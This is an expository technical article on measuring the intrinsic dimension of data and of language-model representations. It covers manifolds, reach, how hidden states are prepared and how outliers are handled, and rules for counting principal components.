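# Intrinsic dimension of data and model representations: how it is measured and what it shows

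## What dimension means for a cloud of vectors

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent coordinates needed to specify any item's position within it. Machine-learning researchers estimate it for photographs, text and the internal states of neural networks, and the estimates are usually far lower than the number of values recorded for each item. The same papers often report other quantities under the name "dimension", and mistaking one for another causes much confusion.

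To measure the dimension of a dataset, we first represent each item as a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. A 64-by-64-pixel greyscale photograph becomes a list of 4,096 brightness values. An email can become a list of word counts, one for each word in a dictionary. If all the lists have the same length, each item is a point in a space with that many axes, and the dataset is a cloud of points with distances and directions between them.

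A language model also turns text into vectors. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each one in a table with one row per vocabulary token. That row is the token embedding, and it is the same whatever the surrounding text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position, called the hidden state, from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The word "bank" therefore has different hidden states after "river" and after "savings". In a typical 7-billion-parameter model, all these vectors have 4,096 coordinates.

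The geometry of hidden states matters because the model computes its predictions directly from them. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the score of each possible next token $t$ as $\ell_t(h) = \langle w_t, h\rangle + b_t$, where $h$ is the hidden state after the last layer and $w_t$ is a vector belonging to that token. The model multiplies each entry of $h$ by the matching entry of $w_t$, adds up the products, and adds a constant $b_t$. Hidden states that lie close together therefore give similar scores.

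### Ambient, linear and intrinsic dimension

Take a circle of radius 1 in a space with 1,000 coordinates, tilted so that it lines up with none of the axes. To write it down, pick two perpendicular vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, each with 1,000 entries. The points of the circle are

$$x(\theta) = \cos\theta \; u + \sin\theta \; v.$$

Each point is a list of 1,000 numbers, so the *ambient dimension* is 1,000. All the points lie in the plane that $u$ and $v$ span, and no line contains them all, so the *linear dimension* is 2. A single number, the angle $\theta$, is enough to locate a point on the circle, so the *intrinsic dimension* is 1.

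Ambient dimension depends mostly on how the data are recorded. Doubling the side of a 64-by-64-pixel photograph raises its ambient dimension from 4,096 to 16,384 without adding any new way for the scene to vary. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) constructs a family of images controlled by one angle, and the images lie on a one-dimensional curve at every resolution.

Linear dimension is never smaller than intrinsic dimension, but it can be much larger. For example, the curve with the 1,000 coordinates $\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta$ and so on up to $\cos 500\theta, \sin 500\theta$ has intrinsic dimension 1, because the single number $\theta$ fixes a point's position on it. Its linear dimension is 1,000, because the curve spreads equally along all 1,000 directions.

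"Independent coordinates" can be made exact in several ways, which Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*. One is to cover the set with boxes of side $\epsilon$, count the boxes $N(\epsilon)$, and watch the count as the boxes shrink:

$$d = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\log N(\epsilon)}{\log(1/\epsilon)}.$$

Halving the side of the boxes used to cover a set doubles the number of boxes needed for a curve, quadruples it for a surface, and multiplies it by $2^d$ for a set of dimension $d$. Fractal sets can have a dimension between two whole numbers. For smooth surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts, the usual definitions of dimension all give the same whole number.

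"Intrinsic dimension" also has a different meaning when applied to a training problem or to fine-tuning. There it is roughly the smallest number of adjustable parameters needed for a model to reach a given performance, so it describes the model's weights and does not directly measure the shape of its vectors.

### Variance and principal components

The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is large when the two rise and fall together, as the brightness of neighbouring pixels does. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses all the variances and covariances to find the direction through the centred cloud along which the points vary most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to those already found, until none remain. In *Algorithms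 for manifold learning*, Cayton (2005) gives the example of points on a plane in three-dimensional space, for which PCA returns two directions that span the plane and a third with no variance. For the tilted circle, PCA returns two directions that each carry half the variance and 998 that carry none.

Real measurements have noise, so the zeros are never exact. Suppose every coordinate of every point on the circle has independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The circle contributes a total variance of 1, and the noise contributes $1{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 0.1$, spread evenly over all 1,000 directions. Strictly, the linear dimension is now 1,000. Researchers therefore report the number of components needed to explain a stated share of the variance, and the result can depend heavily on the share they choose. With a very large sample, the two leading components explain about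 91% of the variance, so a 90% cutoff gives a dimension of 2. Raising the cutoff to 95% gives 450, because each component past the second adds only 0.0001 of variance.

PCA also cannot flatten a curved surface. Cayton's example is the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet curled up in three-dimensional space. Two coordinates are enough to locate any point on the sheet, but no plane contains it, so PCA misses its two-dimensional structure.

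### Manifolds and reach

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension near every point. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, since any short piece of it is a slightly bent line segment, and the surface of a sphere is a two-dimensional one. A figure of eight is not a manifold, because it looks like an X at the crossing point. Neither is a disc with a thread attached to its edge, because the disc has dimension 2 and the thread has dimension 1.

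Some manifolds are much harder to recognise from samples than others, and their reach is the usual measure of how well behaved they are. In *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold*, Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017) define reach as the largest distance such that any point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle, while any point closer to the circle has a single nearest point on it. A flat plane has infinite reach. Reach can also be thought of as the radius of the largest ball that can roll freely over the whole manifold.

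The reach is small if the manifold bends sharply, because a ball cannot roll into a bend tighter than its own radius. It is also small if the manifold has a bottleneck, where parts that are far apart along the surface pass close to each other in the surrounding space. For example, a circle pinched into a peanut shape with a waist 0.1 across has a reach of at most 0.05, however gentle its bends are.

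Reach also sets a safe limit on noise, because a point moved off the manifold by less than the reach still has a single nearest point on it. In the noisy circle above, the errors move each point about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.32$ from its true position. This is well below the reach of 1, so practically every noisy point still has one nearest point on the circle. The same errors exceed the reach of the peanut, so the guarantee no longer applies, but they do little harm here. Nearly all of the error is perpendicular to the plane of the peanut, and that part adds the same amount to the squared distance from every point of the peanut, so it cannot change which one is nearest. The part within the plane is only about 0.01 in each direction, while the middle of the waist is 0.05 from either side. Errors of 0.05 within the plane would often move a point at the waist closer to the wrong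 side.

### The manifold hypothesis

Bennett (1969), in *The intrinsic dimensionality of signal collections*, defined the dimension of a collection of signals as the number of free parameters a hypothetical generator would need to closely approximate each signal.

This idea became a working assumption of machine learning around 2000, with methods for flattening curved data. Tenenbaum et al. (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, took 698 rendered images of a face, each 64 pixels square, that differed in left-right pose, up-down pose and lighting. PCA overestimated the number of degrees of freedom. Their method, Isomap, measures distance along the data by adding up short hops between neighbouring points, and it found three dimensions. Its three axes correlated at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92 with the two pose angles and the lighting direction. The faces were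 an easy test because they had three degrees of freedom by construction. The researchers did not expect a set of handwritten 2s to have the same dimension throughout.

Cayton wrote in 2005 that the dimensionality of many datasets is "only artificially high", because a few underlying parameters generate the thousands of recorded features. By the time of *Representation Learning* (2012), a widely used review, this idea had its present name and form. The *manifold hypothesis* is that real high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. The review's motivation covers images, sounds and text. For example, random pixel values produce static, and practically never a picture of a face or a street. A footnote in the review allows data to lie off the manifold, as long as they thin out quickly away from it, and allows for several separate manifolds of different dimensions.

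Why should the hypothesis hold at all? Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, point to physics. An object seen under changing light and from changing angles can only produce images that the laws of optics allow, and those have few knobs. They also turned the slogan into something that can be false. Fix a dimension $d$, a maximum volume $V$ (length for a curve, area for a surface), a minimum reach $\tau$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Then ask whether some manifold $M$ within those limits satisfies

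$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}(x, M)^2\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is a random draw from the data's distribution. Without the four numbers there is little to test, and in practice nobody knows them beforehand. *Manifold learning* (2023), a survey, judges such tests not yet practically useful for that reason.

*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) notes that the hypothesis cannot hold when the coordinates are independent of one another. For example, a thousand independent random numbers fill a thousand dimensions.

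Writers now use "the manifold hypothesis" for claims of different strength. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) separates a "local" hypothesis, that one particular dataset has manifold structure, from a "global" one, that real-world datasets in general tend to have it. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) also uses the term "local manifold hypothesis", but means that each small neighbourhood of token embeddings lies near its own manifold, with no single manifold for the whole embedding table. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* makes the strongest claim of the three, that each layer of a language model has one smooth connected manifold containing every hidden state. The evidence is mixed, and *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) lists tokens in several models at which a statistical test rejects the hypothesis.

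People care about the hypothesis largely because of the curse of dimensionality. Suppose a learner needs at least one example in every cell of a grid with ten cells along each axis. That takes 1,000 examples in three dimensions and $10^{4096}$ in 4,096 dimensions, far more than any dataset could contain. If the data have only three degrees of freedom, the learner should need closer to 1,000. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) gives this as the reason neural networks can learn from high-dimensional inputs.

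That explanation is incomplete, because data with low intrinsic dimension can still be very hard to learn from. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) considered data on manifolds inside a cube with $n$ axes. They constructed curves, which have intrinsic dimension 1, that bend only gently but wind through exponentially many of the cube's corner regions. When the inputs lie on such curves, learning even a network with one hidden layer takes exponentially many steps for a broad class of algorithms that includes idealised gradient descent. The difficulty comes from the length of the curves. Coming within $\epsilon$ of every point on a manifold of dimension $d$ takes on the order of $\mathrm{Vol}/\epsilon^d$ samples, so a small $d$ is not enough when the volume is enormous. Kiani and colleagues proved that if the volume is also limited,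 learning becomes feasible by interpolating between nearby examples, but they warn that real data may not meet that limit.

### Why a finite dataset has no dimension of its own

Binnie and colleagues explain why the intrinsic dimension of a dataset cannot be defined as the fewest parameters that describe its points. A single one-dimensional curve can pass through any finite set of points in a space of any dimension, so every dataset would have dimension 1 at most. The separate points could even count as a manifold of dimension 0.

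We can avoid this by limiting how sharply the curve may bend and how close it may come back to itself. For example, 10,000 points on a 100-by-100 grid, spaced 0.01 apart, fill a square of side 1. A curve that runs back and forth along successive rows passes through all of them. It is about 100 units long, and its turns are half-circles of radius 0.005, which is also its reach. Suppose we allow only curves that stay inside the square and have a reach of at least 0.05. Such a curve has a strip of width 0.1 around it that never overlaps itself. The strip must fit into the square plus a margin of 0.05, an area of 1.21, so the curve can be at most about 12 units long. But a path through 10,000 points that are all at least 0.01 apart is at least 99.99 units long. No permitted curve can therefore pass through all the points, and the smallest dimension left is 2.

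The difference grows with more data. The shortest path through a million points in the square is about 1,000 units long, while points drawn from a curve 12 units long never need a path longer than 12. In *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold*, Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2016) use this difference in a test that compares the length of the shortest path through the sample with a threshold. The threshold depends on the reach, so some circularity remains, and they call the test's practical performance questionable. They also show that some limit on reach is unavoidable, because a curve that nearly fills a cube is hard to tell from the cube.

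Linear dimension has a milder version of the same defect. Any $N$ points lie in a flat space of $N-1$ dimensions, so a set of 500 hidden states from any model has a linear dimension of at most 499, even if each state has 4,096 coordinates.

Intrinsic dimension is a property of the distribution that the points come from, or more exactly of its support, the region where it can place points. The dataset is only evidence about that region. Hidden states fit this picture well because running the model on more text produces more of them, though their distribution depends on which text is used. Token embeddings fit it badly because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has only 32,000 embeddings, and no more can be sampled. To give the embedding table a dimension, a researcher has to assume that its rows come from a distribution. *Revisiting Anisotropy*, for example, treats the embeddings as samples from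 distributions over local manifolds.

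## Choosing and preparing the points to measure

A dimension estimate describes the distribution the points come from, so the choice of points determines which distribution we measure. For a language model, researchers usually choose one of three point clouds.

The dimension of the token embedding matrix describes how the model arranges its vocabulary before it reads any text. Measuring it doesn't require choosing prompts, so everyone who uses the same model gets the same points. However, a token that almost never occurs counts as much as "the". Frequent and rare tokens also behave differently during training. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* followed embeddings through the training of Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of open models, and found that the embeddings of more frequent tokens moved less around their average positions. The correlation between this movement and the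 logarithm of token frequency was about −0.5.

Taking the hidden state at the last position of each prompt gives one point per prompt, and the dimension of the resulting cloud describes how many ways the prompts differ inside the model. In a model that reads from left to right, only the hidden state at the last position depends on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) chose this position for these reasons in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They cut 50,000 distinct 20-token sequences from each of three text collections and ran them through five models in groups of 10,000.

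The hidden states at all positions of a single prompt also form a point cloud, and its dimension describes how varied the tokens of one text are. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) estimated a separate dimension for each of 2,244 prompts, using the first 1,024 tokens of each. The points within a prompt are not independent draws, because each hidden state depends on the tokens before it.

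Viswanathan and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension at around 10 within a prompt and around 40 for last positions across a dataset.

### Shuffling the tokens

The two clouds of hidden states respond in opposite ways to the same change in the text. Viswanathan and colleagues split each 1,024-token prompt into equal blocks, from 4 blocks of 256 tokens up to 1,024 blocks of one token, and shuffled the blocks. BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share, fell from 1.00 for the intact prompt to 0.03 for the fully shuffled one. In Llama 3 8B, the intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and more shuffling made the peak higher. Llama adds no position information to its embeddings, so shuffling leaves the cloud of embeddings unchanged, and the extra dimensions must come from the layers.

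Cheng and colleagues shuffled their text collections before cutting out the sequences, and the dimension of the last-position cloud fell. The disagreement between the two groups is not explained by their use of different texts. In an earlier version of the within-prompt study, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, also took a 20-token stretch from each of their 2,244 prompts and looked only at its last position. When they measured it this way, shuffling lowered the peak in the same model with the same prompts.

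Why the direction flips is not settled. For a single prompt, the researchers argue that tokens of a coherent text share meaning, which keeps the dimension low until shuffling breaks the connection. For last positions, their earlier version argued the reverse, that shuffled prompts share less meaning and this lowers the dimension. Cheng and colleagues' explanation seems more plausible there. They attribute the high dimension to linguistic processing of the whole sequence, and a scrambled sequence gives the model little to process. In support of this, they found no peak in untrained models, and in Pythia the peak grew during training.

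### Centring, scaling and duplicates

Centring subtracts the average vector from every point. Suppose hidden states have 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and one of those coordinates has an average of 2,200 while the rest average zero. After centring, all directions have equal variance, and it takes 3,687 components to reach 90% of the total. Without centring, a single direction holds 99.9% of the total squared length, so one component is enough. Both calculations are called "explained variance". *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) leaves its vectors uncentred and warns that its "explained variance" is a share of squared length. Centring has no effect on neighbour-distance estimators, because shifting every point by the same vector leaves the distances between points unchanged.

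Scaling each coordinate means dividing it by its standard deviation, so that PCA works on correlations instead of covariances. It is the natural choice when the coordinates have different units, such as age and income, and it stops one high-variance coordinate from dominating. But a coordinate that hardly varies, such as a corner pixel that is black in nearly every photograph, then counts as much as any other, and any noise in it is scaled up too. The result also depends on the axes, since rotating the cloud can change a correlation-based component count but not a covariance-based one. Whitening goes further and gives every principal component the same variance. Full whitening makes the component count useless, because reaching 90% of the variance then always takes 90% of the directions.

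Normalising length divides every vector by its own length. There is a good argument for doing this in models such as Llama and Pythia, because they normalise each hidden state before the next layer's main computations use it. But it can remove a real degree of freedom. For example, it moves the points of a filled disc centred on the origin onto the unit circle, which reduces the intrinsic dimension from 2 to 1. The order of centring and normalising also matters. If the disc lies far from the origin, normalising first squeezes it into a small patch, while centring first gives the circle.

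Duplicates mainly harm neighbour-distance estimators, which divide one distance by another and fail when the nearest neighbour is at distance zero. Duplicate points are common in language models. If a word occurs 30 times in a prompt, a model that adds no position information to its embeddings starts with 30 identical points. The hidden state at the first position depends on no other token, so prompts that start with the same marker have exactly the same vector there at every layer. Cheng and colleagues avoided repeated prompts by sampling distinct sequences without replacement.

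### Anisotropy and extreme values

A cloud of points is anisotropic if it does not spread evenly in all directions. In language models, the vectors often occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between their vectors). *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) found the Pythia models considerably more anisotropic than state-space models, which process text through a running summary instead of attention.

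Much of the anisotropy comes from a few coordinates with extremely large values, which are of two kinds. *Outlier dimensions* are large for most inputs. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median size over 50,000 text fragments was among the largest 1% of all values in the layer. They found between 4 and 38, out of several thousand coordinates, in the last layers of eight models. *Massive activations* occur only at particular tokens, often the first one, and mostly in the middle layers. They are rarer and larger, at around 1,000 times the average value. They also point in nearly the same direction for different inputs, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports for Qwen3-4B.

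To see how much variance these values hold, Delisle and Tan measured the first principal component's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models and found 70% to 99.9% (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They then refitted PCA without the first token, and without any of the special markers that tokenisers insert. The table gives the share in per cent for texts of up to 128 tokens.

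| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Without special markers either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no starting marker added | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Dropping the first token is therefore enough for GPT-2 and for Llama in its usual setting, but not for Pythia or Qwen, where other positions also have massive activations. Image models have the same problem. In DINOv2, the first principal component accounted for 96% of the variance of the image-patch vectors, compared with 4% in a version trained with extra "register" tokens that hold the large values instead.

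A small calculation shows how few large values it takes. Let 4,095 uncorrelated coordinates have variance 1 each, and let one more coordinate be 0 for every token except one in 128, where it has the value $A$. The variance of this coordinate is

$$\frac{1}{128}\cdot\frac{127}{128}\,A^2 \approx 0.00775\,A^2.$$

A coordinate that takes a large value $A$ in one token in 128 holds 90% of the total variance once its own variance is nine times that of all the other coordinates together, or 36,855. This happens when $A$ reaches about 2,181, and one component is then enough to reach 90%. If we drop the tokens with the large value, the number of components needed rises to 3,686. Centring does not help, because so few tokens have the large value that the average hardly reflects it.

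Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved a general version for uncentred vectors in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. If the squared length of one token's vector is $c$ times the sum of the others' squared lengths, the leading direction holds at least $c/(c+1)$ of the total squared length. This follows because the long vector's own direction captures all of that vector's squared length, and the leading direction captures at least as much as any other. In a 128-token prompt where one vector is 100 times as long as each of the rest, $c$ is about 79 and the share is at least 98.7%.

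Such collapses appear in published component counts. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports that 90% of the variance in Pythia-6.9B required 1,952 components in the first layer, 1 in the middle layer and 1,925 in the last. The middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B required 2,051. The collapse coincided with extreme values, the largest of which were around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 30 to 40 in Llama. Llama does have massive activations, as the table shows, but Li and Subramani probably missed them because they collected hidden states only at chosen words. Llama's tokeniser puts a marker before the text, so its large first vector never entered their point cloud. GPT-2 has no such marker by default, so its large first vector is included when a chosen word starts the sentence.

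Filtering vectors by length is more general than dropping the first token, but the threshold has to be chosen carefully. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed vectors longer than five times the median. This removed 0.8% of the vectors, about one per 128-token text, and cut the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. In layer 30, a cutoff of ten times the median reduced the share from 75% to 8%, while a cutoff of twenty times removed nothing. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* also uses a factor of 20, but applies it to squared length, so its cutoff is only about 4.5 times the median length.

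The same concentration makes explained variance a poor measure of reconstruction quality. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild hidden states from a few learned directions, on Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

Massive activations affect neighbour-distance estimators less, because one distant token in 128 changes few neighbour distances. A large coordinate that varies across all tokens does affect these estimators. In a digit-image experiment described later, one irrelevant direction, brightness, lowered the estimate.

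Deleting outlier coordinates before measuring may remove information that the model uses. When Macocco and colleagues set the 36 outlier dimensions in the last layer of Pythia-12B to zero, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 43.0% to 34.3%. Zeroing 36 random coordinates made almost no difference. The outlier dimensions mostly raise the scores of common words such as "the". An estimate without them describes the rest of the representation, so it is best to report estimates both with and without them.

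### How anisotropy arises in training

Massive activations appear early in training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in saved checkpoints of two Pythia models that the first token's vector became very long around step 1,000 of 143,000. The spread of variance over directions collapsed at the same time and stayed collapsed. In Llama 3 8B, they tested whether the long vector causes the collapse by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the starting marker. The marker's vector was then at most twice as long as the others, and the collapse did not occur. The experiment shows that the long vector causes the collapse, but not why the vector becomes long during training.

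*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* proposes that anisotropy in general arises from a feedback loop in training. The update to a weight matrix is a sum of products of error signals and input vectors, so directions in which the inputs vary strongly get larger updates. Later activations then depend more on those directions, and the next updates favour them again. To test this, Bernas and colleagues found the leading directions of ten models' activations early in training and measured how much of the training gradient fell along them. The amount per direction was often ten or more times that along an equal number of directions perpendicular to the leading ones.

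They conclude that anisotropy is mainly set early, because the effect weakened later in training. In the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, for example, the ratio fell from 20.6 to 1.6, but in the middle layer of ModernCamemBERT it rose from 66 to 337. The significance test is coarse because it compares each result with only 20 random sets of directions, so the p-value cannot be below 0.048. The experiment supports a link between strong directions and large gradients, but it included no intervention on the loop, so it does not show that the loop causes anisotropy.

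### What a paper has to state

"One component explains 90% of the variance in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B" is true if the starting marker is among the points and false if it is not. To make such a number reproducible, a paper has to give:

- the model, the training checkpoint and the layer, and whether the vectors come from before or after the final normalisation;
- the text collection, the number and length of the prompts, the positions that supply the points, and the total number of points (how many are enough is a question of sampling error);
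- whether the tokeniser added a starting marker, and whether the researchers dropped the first token or other special markers;
- any length filter, with its threshold, whether it applies to length or squared length, and the share of points it removed;
- whether they centred the data, scaled the coordinates or normalised the lengths, and in which order;
- how they handled duplicates;
- the first component's share of the variance before and after these steps.

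## Counting principal components

Once the points are fixed, the most common way to measure their dimension is to run PCA and count the components that matter. PCA is a standard calculation with one right answer, but the count also depends on the rule for deciding which components matter. For the same data, one rule can give a count many times larger than another.

### From points to eigenvalues

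Take $N$ points with $D$ coordinates each. The procedure has six steps:

1. Subtract the average vector $\bar x$ from every point.
2. Form the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (x_n-\bar x)(x_n-\bar x)^\top$, a $D$-by-$D$ table. Row $i$, column $j$ holds the covariance of coordinates $i$ and $j$.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the directions $v$ for which $\Sigma v = \lambda v$, and sort them by their eigenvalues $\lambda$, largest first.
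4. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them. This gives the component's explained variance.
5. Add up these shares, starting from the largest.
6. Apply a rule that decides where to stop.

Each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is the variance of the points along its eigenvector. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) derive this in *Principal component analysis*. The variance along a direction $a$ of length 1 is $a^\top\Sigma a$, and maximising it while keeping the length fixed leads to $\Sigma a = \lambda a$. The variance along $a$ is then $a^\top \lambda a = \lambda$.

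For example, the points (12, 21), (11, 22), (8, 19) and (9, 18) have mean (10, 20), and subtracting it leaves (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). Each coordinate has variance 2.5, and their covariance is 2. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 4.5, along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together, and 0.5, along the other diagonal. The first component therefore explains 90% of the variance and the second 10%.

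Software usually computes the singular values of the centred data matrix, which has one row per point, rather than forming the covariance matrix. Squaring them and dividing by $N$ gives the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Some programs divide by $N-1$, which doesn't change each component's share of the variance.

Jolliffe and Cadima give an example with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first component explains 78.8% of the variance and reflects overall size, and the second explains 16.7% and reflects shape, so two components pass a 95% threshold. When each measurement is scaled to variance 1, the first two components explain only 93.7%, so passing the threshold takes at least three.

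### A fixed share of the variance

The most common rule keeps the fewest components that together explain a chosen share of the variance, such as 80, 90, 95 or 99%. If we replace every point by its projection onto the first $q$ components, the average squared error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, and no other flat $q$-dimensional space gives a smaller error. A 90% threshold therefore means accepting an average squared error of up to 10% of the total variance.

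The choice of 90% over 95% has no mathematical basis, however. Jolliffe and Cadima call 70% "a common, if subjective, cut-off point", and *A memory-based method to select the number of relevant components* (2019) gives 70% to 90% as the usual range. The choice can change how many components are counted, as it did for the noisy circle.

### Gaps and elbows

Another approach is to look for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. In 1966 the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed plotting them in decreasing order, on what is now called a scree plot, and stopping at the "elbow" where the curve flattens.

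The elbow has a theoretical justification when the data consist of a few strong directions plus independent noise of equal strength in every entry. The noise produces a block of singular values with a sharp upper edge, and Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, point out that the elbow sits at this edge. For an $n \times n$ matrix with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the edge is at about $2\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. They proved that a slightly higher cutoff, $(4/\sqrt{3})\sqrt{n}\,\sigma \approx 2.31\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, recovers the signal with the least squared error. *ScreeNOT* (2020) extends this to noise that is correlated between coordinates.

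Without such a block of noise, the elbow may only reflect how the plot is drawn. If the eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the curve on a square plot of the first $m$ components bends most sharply near component $\sqrt{m}$. The elbow is then at the fourth or fifth component if the plot shows 20, and near the 32nd if it shows 1,000.

### Comparing each eigenvalue with a benchmark

Kaiser's rule keeps every component whose eigenvalue is above the average. If each coordinate has been scaled to variance 1, the average eigenvalue is 1, so a component must explain more variance than a single original variable. *A dichotomous behavior of Guttman-Kaiser criterion from equi-correlated normal population* (2022) gives this as the rationale. The requirement is reasonable for summarising many variables with fewer, but it has little to do with dimension. If data fill all their dimensions evenly,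 the true eigenvalues are equal, and chance puts about half of the measured ones above the average. Some researchers lower the threshold to 70% of the average, which *How Many Components should be Retained from a Multivariate Time Series PCA?* (2016) describes as more conservative.

The broken-stick rule uses a benchmark that differs for each component. Break a stick of length 1 at $D-1$ random places and sort the $D$ pieces by length. On average, the $k$-th longest piece has length

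$$b_k = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=k}^{D}\frac{1}{j}.$$

The rule keeps the leading components as long as each one's share of the variance exceeds $b_k$. Binnie and colleagues find no theoretical basis for assuming that the eigenvalues of unstructured data are distributed like the pieces of a broken stick. Permutation tests avoid this assumption by shuffling the data to build a benchmark.

Fukunaga and Olsen proposed in 1971 to keep every eigenvalue above a set fraction $\alpha$ of the largest, often 5%. Limiting the ratio of the largest to the smallest kept eigenvalue to 10 is the same rule with $\alpha = 10\%$. The rule is simple, but one unusually large eigenvalue raises the threshold for all the others.

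### Minka's Bayesian choice

Minka, in *Automatic choice of dimensionality for PCA*, treated the number of components as a choice between statistical models. In the model with $k$ components, every point is a Gaussian signal with $k$ dimensions plus Gaussian noise of equal strength in all $D$ directions. Its covariance matrix has $k$ larger eigenvalues followed by $D-k$ equal ones. For each $k$, Minka computes how probable the data are, averaged over all the parameter values that the model allows, and chooses the $k$ with the highest result. A simplified version is

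$$\ln p(\text{data}\mid k) \approx -\frac{N}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\lambda_j \;-\; \frac{N(D-k)}{2}\ln \hat v_k \;-\; \frac{m+k}{2}\ln N,$$

where $\hat v_k$ is the average of the eigenvalues left out and $m = Dk - k(k+1)/2$. The first two terms measure how well the model fits, which always improves or stays the same as $k$ grows. The last term is a penalty for the extra parameters.

This rule has the most complete theory of those that choose a whole number of components. If the data follow the model, it is guaranteed to find the right $k$ given enough data. The simplified version needs plenty of data. It did poorly in a test with 10 points in 15 dimensions, where Minka's full approximation is the better choice. *A Corrected Criterion for Selecting the Optimum Number of Principal Components* (Kazianka and Pilz, 2009) later corrected the full criterion.

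The guarantee matters less when the model is wrong. On 301 face images, Minka's method chose 120 dimensions, far more than people usually use to extract features. Minka took this as a sign that the model does not describe face images well.

### Participation ratio and effective rank

The participation ratio avoids a cutoff by computing a soft count from all the eigenvalues:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

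If $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly $n$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes how, as one of the $n$ shrinks, the ratio falls gradually from $n$ towards $n-1$, while the exact rank stays at $n$ until that eigenvalue reaches zero. The ratio also equals $r/(1+s^2/\mu^2)$, where $r$ is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, $\mu$ their mean and $s^2$ their variance. It is therefore the rank, reduced according to how uneven the non-zero eigenvalues are.

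The measure came from physics, where its inverse shows whether a wave spreads through a whole material or stays at a few sites. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) uses the measure to avoid "an arbitrary threshold of variance", and *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies it to a network's hidden activations and weights.

The participation ratio still involves a choice, which is to square the eigenvalues, and this gives the largest ones the most weight. If the first component holds a share $s$ of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed $1/s^2$. With the starting marker included, the first component of Llama-3.1-8B's middle layer held 96.6% of the variance, so the participation ratio there is at most 1.07, however the remaining variance is spread across the other 4,095 directions.

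The entropy-based effective rank gives small eigenvalues more weight. It turns the eigenvalues into shares $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ and computes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the rank, and used a 1960 theorem by Campbell to interpret it. If $R$ independent random vectors have $M$ coordinates each, exactly describing all products of one coordinate from each vector takes $M^R$ coefficients. As $R$ grows, about $K$ of these coefficients are enough for the error to approach zero, and $K^{1/R}$ approaches the effective rank. The effective rank is therefore the average number of significant dimensions per vector.

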